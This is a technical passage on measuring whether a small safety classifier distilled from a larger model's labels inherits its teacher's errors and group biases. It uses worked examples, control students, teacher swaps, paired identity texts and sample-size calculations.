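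### Building the test set

Several people should label each test text without seeing the teacher's verdict. Asking them to correct the verdict instead pulls their labels towards the teacher's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled texts with or without a model's suggestions. Workers often adopted the suggestions, which made them more confident but no faster. Scoring models against the labels made with suggestions raised F1 by as much as 0.56 for some categories. Experts are susceptible too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), their agreement with a model, measured by kappa, was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

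People can settle their disagreements about labels without the model's help. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently classified 100 mistakes pupils made in maths tutoring. They disagreed on 29 and resolved these in about 90 minutes without seeing any model's classification.

The annotators also need to understand the language they are judging. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites an experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its likely dialect. Including the dialect in the instructions takes almost no effort, but it is no substitute for annotators who speak it.

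The test set must contain enough of the teacher's errors to study. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of texts, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 100 errors. Extra texts of a kind the teacher may mislabel are useful, but the developer should score them separately so that they don't distort the overall rates.

### Comparing the student, the teacher and people

Suppose a teacher gets 100 of 1,000 test texts wrong. The student gets 70 of those 100 texts wrong, plus 30 that the teacher got right. A control student, trained on human labels, gets 35 of those 100 texts wrong, plus 50 that the teacher got right.

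| | Student | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 100 texts the teacher got wrong | 70 | 35 |
| Errors on the 900 texts the teacher got right | 30 | 50 |
| Accuracy on human labels | 90% | 91.5% |
| Agreement with the teacher | 94% | 88.5% |
| Error overlap with the teacher | 0.54 | 0.23 |

The student's error overlap with the teacher is 70 / (100 + 100 − 70), or 0.54. If the student's 100 errors were independent of the teacher's, the two models would share about 10, for an overlap of 0.05.

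Accuracy alone doesn't show which of the teacher's errors a student has inherited. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) counts the wrong labels that a student corrects (F) separately from the right labels that it gets wrong (L). On n texts, the student's accuracy minus that of the labels is (F − L)/n. If F and L are both 30, the student is exactly as accurate as its teacher, although the two disagree on 60 texts. Agreement with the labels is no better as a guide to accuracy. In the paper's experiments, students reproduced about 97.7% of the labels both when 90.7% of the labels were correct and when only 53.6% were.

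A high error overlap doesn't prove inheritance either. In a chapter of *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (November 2026), Timoneda and Vallejo Vera measured the overlap between models on tasks that people had already labelled. The tasks included identifying uncivil tweets by US politicians and classifying threats.

| Average error overlap | Uncivil tweets | Threats |
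|---|---|---|
| Between general language models | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Between those models and RoBERTa trained on human labels | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Expected if errors were independent | 0.13 | 0.12 |

None of the general models in this study taught another, yet their errors overlapped about as much as the student's and teacher's do in the worked example. Two of the five entries for tweets were the same model with different prompts, but even the lowest overlap was 0.44. RoBERTa is the closest to a control student here, and its errors still overlapped with the general models' about twice as much as they would by chance. An overlap of 0.24 can therefore occur without inheritance, and one of 0.54 could have several causes.

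### The control student

The test needs a control because some texts are hard for any classifier. In the worked example, the control was not trained on the teacher's labels, but it misclassified 35% of the 100 texts the teacher got wrong, compared with 5.6% of the other texts. Without the control, a developer might attribute all 70 errors the distilled classifier shared with the teacher to the teacher's labels.

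The better estimate of inheritance is the difference between the two students on the teacher's errors:

P(student wrong | teacher wrong) − P(control wrong | teacher wrong) = 70% − 35% = 35 percentage points.

This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 100 texts. If 5 of the control's 35 errors are on texts that the student gets right, the 95% interval is roughly 24 to 46 points. A test set of 200 texts would include only 20 teacher errors, which would make the interval more than twice as wide.

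The teacher's labels helped on the other 900 texts, where the student made 20 fewer errors than the control, perhaps because the human training labels contained more random mistakes. Over all 1,000 texts, the student made 15 more errors than the control. A developer might accept that if the errors are scattered, but not if most of them are on texts in one dialect or about one religion.

The two students should have the same architecture, training texts and settings, and differ only in their labels. Different people should label the control's training data and the test set, or the control will score higher for having learned the test labelers' habits. The developer should also train each student several times and average the results, since Lu and Smith found that the same classifier can change many of its verdicts between runs. If human labels for the whole training set cost too much, the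 developer can train both students on a smaller shared subset. That may understate the inherited bias, because a student with more teacher labels can learn the teacher's errors more precisely.

A cheaper substitute is to have new annotators label the same texts and see where they go wrong. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, use this to estimate how many of a model's errors come from ambiguity in the task. For each type of error, they calculate the part due to the task as

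h / (h + m) × m,

where h is the new annotators' error rate and m is the model's. With h = 5% and m = 10%, they would attribute 3.3 of the 10 points to the task. But the formula uses only the rates, so it gives the same answer whether people and the model fail on the same texts or on entirely different ones. It also cannot show what a small student would have done with better labels.

### Swapping the teacher

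The developer can also test for inherited bias without human training labels, by relabeling the training texts with another model and retraining the student. If the original teacher's labels caused an error, the error should shrink where the new teacher is right, and new errors should appear where it is wrong.

Suppose the new teacher also gets 100 test texts wrong, including 40 that the original teacher got wrong. Those 40 can't show whether the student's errors come from the labels, because both teachers give them the same wrong label. The useful evidence comes from the 60 texts that only the original teacher got wrong and the 60 that only the new one did. If retraining on the new teacher's labels reduces the student's errors on the first 60 from 42 to 20 and raises its errors on the second 60 to about 42, the errors have changed with the labels. If the student still gets 42 of the first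 60 wrong, the original labels were probably not the cause.

The new teacher should therefore rarely make the same errors as the original, and choosing one from a different developer doesn't guarantee that. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two models.

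Lewis and Fu's gaze experiment uses a swap and a control together. One of their labellers was InternVL3, a general model that reads images. Its prompt included the position of another person's face, and for 93.4% of test samples the model returned that position as its answer. So its labels were often right when people were looking at each other and wrong when they were looking at objects. This table shows the average distance between the smaller student's estimate and the point human annotators marked. Image coordinates are scaled from 0 to 1, and lower distances are better.

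| Source of the training labels | Looking at a person | Looking at an object |
|---|---|---|
| People (control) | 0.178 | 0.233 |
| Gaze-LLE, a specialist gaze model | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| InternVL3, with the face position in its prompt | 0.168 | 0.397 |

The student makes the large error on objects only when trained on InternVL3's labels. It learned the copying habit even though nobody gave it the other person's position. Its errors on gaze images don't predict how often safety classifiers inherit bias, but the same experimental design would work for testing them.

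### Paired texts

To test for bias against a group, a developer can write pairs of texts that differ only in an identity term.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a hate speech benchmark, and filled in each one for seven groups. They define a group's excess error as the error rate on its versions minus the average error rate on the other six groups' versions of the same sentences. Four language models each scored above 95% in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts), but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but not the version about women, which it classified as personal dislike.

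Pairing can also show that an apparent bias has another cause. The model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On sentences that were identical except for the group named, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Most of the false alarms were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for some groups and not others. These mistakes are still harmful, but a developer would fix them by training the classifier on reclaimed slurs rather than on the group's name.

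Sometimes changing the identity term also changes the correct label. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a request for a cool LGBTQ+ bar, which can sound exclusionary when "LGBTQ+" is replaced with "straight". They had a language model look for such cases, reviewed the results by hand, and removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts. Without the manual review, the language model might remove pairs that reveal a bias it shares with the classifier.

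Sturman and colleagues also compare the classifier's scores rather than its verdicts. They compute the variance of the scores within each set of matched texts and average the variances across sets. One classifier gave a request for a meme celebrating Jewish culture a score of 0.39 and the Catholic version 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5 it passes both, but if an operator lowers the threshold to 0.3, it blocks only the request about Jewish culture.

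Dialect pairs also need a comparison with misspelled standard English, because a classifier may react to any unfamiliar spelling. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audited the safety filters of image generators with prompts in five English dialects and with standard prompts containing a similar number of typos. The typos did not explain the gap between dialect and standard prompts, so the filters were reacting to dialect rather than to unusual text in general. Indian English showed almost no gap, which is a reason to test dialects separately.

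These paired tests can identify inherited bias only if the developer also runs the teacher and the control on the same pairs. If the gap is 8 points for the teacher, 10 for the student and 2 for the control, the teacher's labels are the likely cause.

### How many texts each group needs

Paired sentences are often artificial, so a developer should also measure false positive rates on real, harmless texts from or about each group. This takes more texts than most audits use. The number needed per group is approximately

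n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' false positive rates. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

| False positive rates | Harmless texts per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 13% and 9% | about 950 |
| 11% and 9% | about 3,500 |

The gap in the middle row is close to the one Chen and colleagues reported between language groups on TikTok, in a test with only 778 acceptable videos in total. If 2% of harmless texts are about a certain group, a developer would need to collect about 47,500 harmless texts at random to get 950 about that group, so it is better to search for them directly.

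Testing with pairs takes fewer texts because pairing removes much of the variation. Suppose a classifier flags both versions in 8% of pairs, only the first group's version in 5%, and only the second group's version in 1%. The groups' flag rates are again 13% and 9%, but about 290 pairs are enough.

Testing many groups for bias can produce false alarms. If there are no real differences, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of safety filters by identity group, reports an interval for each group's flag rate and adjusts its significance tests for the number of comparisons.

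### Checks that miss shared errors

The most common mistake is to let the teacher label the test set. In the worked example, the student then scores 94% and the control 88.5%, although the control is more accurate. Lewis and Fu observed the same reversal. When they scored students against labels from the source that trained them, a student trained on the face-position shortcut had an error of 0.174, lower than the human-trained control's 0.210. Against human labels, the student's error was 0.303.

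Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the estimated difference between two tests' accuracy only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Scoring a student and a control on the teacher's labels is close to that situation.

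If people review only the texts on which student and teacher disagree, they miss the errors that both models make. The re-inspection of WildGuard's test set had the same gap. In the worked example, people would review 60 texts and never see the 70 that both models got wrong, so the student would appear 97% accurate instead of 90%. In medicine this method is called discrepancy analysis, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

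Adding a random sample of the texts on which the student and teacher agree makes it possible to estimate how many errors they share. They agree on 940 texts, and a sample of 200 would contain about 15 shared errors, which gives an estimate of about 70 in all 940.

Agreement among several models is no substitute for human labels either. Cohn and colleagues had three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, classify the 100 tutoring mistakes. The models' kappa with one another was 0.755 to 0.781, but their kappa with the human reference labels was 0.524 to 0.597. A majority vote of the three reached 0.568, no better than the best single model. The models concluded too often that a pupil had misunderstood a concept. In one case the recording cut off before the pupil's answer, so people made no diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

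### Remedies and what they cost

The control shows whether changing the labels can help. If it makes the same errors as the student, the developer probably needs a larger student, more training texts or a clearer policy. If the control avoids those errors, the labels caused them.

A better labelling prompt is the easiest fix to try, but it may not work. Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech to the prompt that lists sex as a protected characteristic. In the worst model, the excess rate of missed hate against women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigrants, and the same model missed more hate against them than before.

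The most direct remedy is to have people relabel the affected texts. At the prices Pangakis and Wolken reported, three labels for each of 1,000 texts would cost about $370 to $560. The developer may not need to relabel them all. If the teacher wrongly flags 600 of 1,000 banter texts, relabelling a random 170 corrects about 102 and brings the share wrongly flagged just below one half. Relabelling 500 brings it down to 30%, which leaves more room for error. Human relabelling can cover the whole kind of text, while the rule-based corrections of Llama Guard 3's labels cover only a few datasets whose origin is known.

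Using the teacher's confidence to choose which texts humans relabel may work worse than choosing at random. When Lewis and Fu replaced about half of one model's object labels with human ones, replacing the least confident labels left an average error of 0.134, while replacing the same number at random left 0.118. Reweighting the existing data can also help if the labels are right but a group's texts are rare. *Not Safe for All* recovered most of the loss in accuracy for its worst-served dialect by training on equal amounts of each dialect. Sturman and colleagues gave more weight to groups with larger errors, which cut the variance of hate scores within matched sets by 66% but lowered performance on the original test by 1.8%.

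**A second teacher** roughly doubles the cost of machine labelling, plus the cost of having people settle the disagreements. It helps only where the two teachers make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The formula applies equally to two teachers that wrongly flag harmless texts. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another it rose slightly.

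If two teachers each wrongly flag 10% of harmless texts, that reduction in ρ lowers their shared false alarms from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each teacher's false alarm rate to 8% has the same effect. Choosing more accurate teachers can therefore help as much as choosing less related ones. The developer still needs people or an examiner unrelated to either teacher for the final test, because a related examiner may share the teachers' preferences.

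A small model trained on human labels may give a more useful second opinion. In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's study, all five general models misclassified 298 tweets, and RoBERTa got 182 of those right. A majority vote would still have misclassified those 182, since the five would outvote RoBERTa. The developer could instead send texts to human reviewers when RoBERTa disagrees with the other models.

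**Changing the threshold** requires no retraining, but it may let through unsafe texts and leave a gap between groups. *How AI Fails* (2025) measured a toxicity model's false positive rate at every threshold and found it higher for African American English than for standard English at all but the extremes. Raising the threshold would reduce false positives for both dialects but still leave a gap between them. A separate threshold for each dialect could close the gap, but the operator would need another classifier to recognise the dialect, and that classifier would also make mistakes.

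**Statistical correction** is useful when the developer wants to know how common unsafe texts are, rather than to judge each one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample with human labels to estimate a model's sensitivity, q₁ (the share of unsafe texts it flags, in this setting), and its specificity, q₀ (the share of safe texts it passes). If the model flags a share f of all texts, the corrected share of unsafe texts is

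(f + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With f = 12.5%, q₁ = 80% and q₀ = 95%, the corrected share is 10%.

The correction can mislead if the developer uses one set of error rates for every group. Suppose 10% of Singlish comments are also unsafe, but the classifier's specificity on them is only 87%. It flags 19.7% of them, and a correction that assumes 95% specificity estimates that 19.6% are unsafe, almost twice the true share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found a similar problem in comparisons between models, where shared error rates sometimes produced confident conclusions in the wrong direction. The developer therefore needs a separate human-labeled sample from each group to estimate its error rates.

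Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend a related method, design-based supervised learning, which uses a random sample of human labels to correct the results of a statistical analysis. It works even if the model's errors are systematic, but the confidence intervals become wider, especially when the human sample is small. Correcting an estimated rate does not change the classifier's individual decisions, so a classifier that blocks harmless Singlish comments will keep blocking them.
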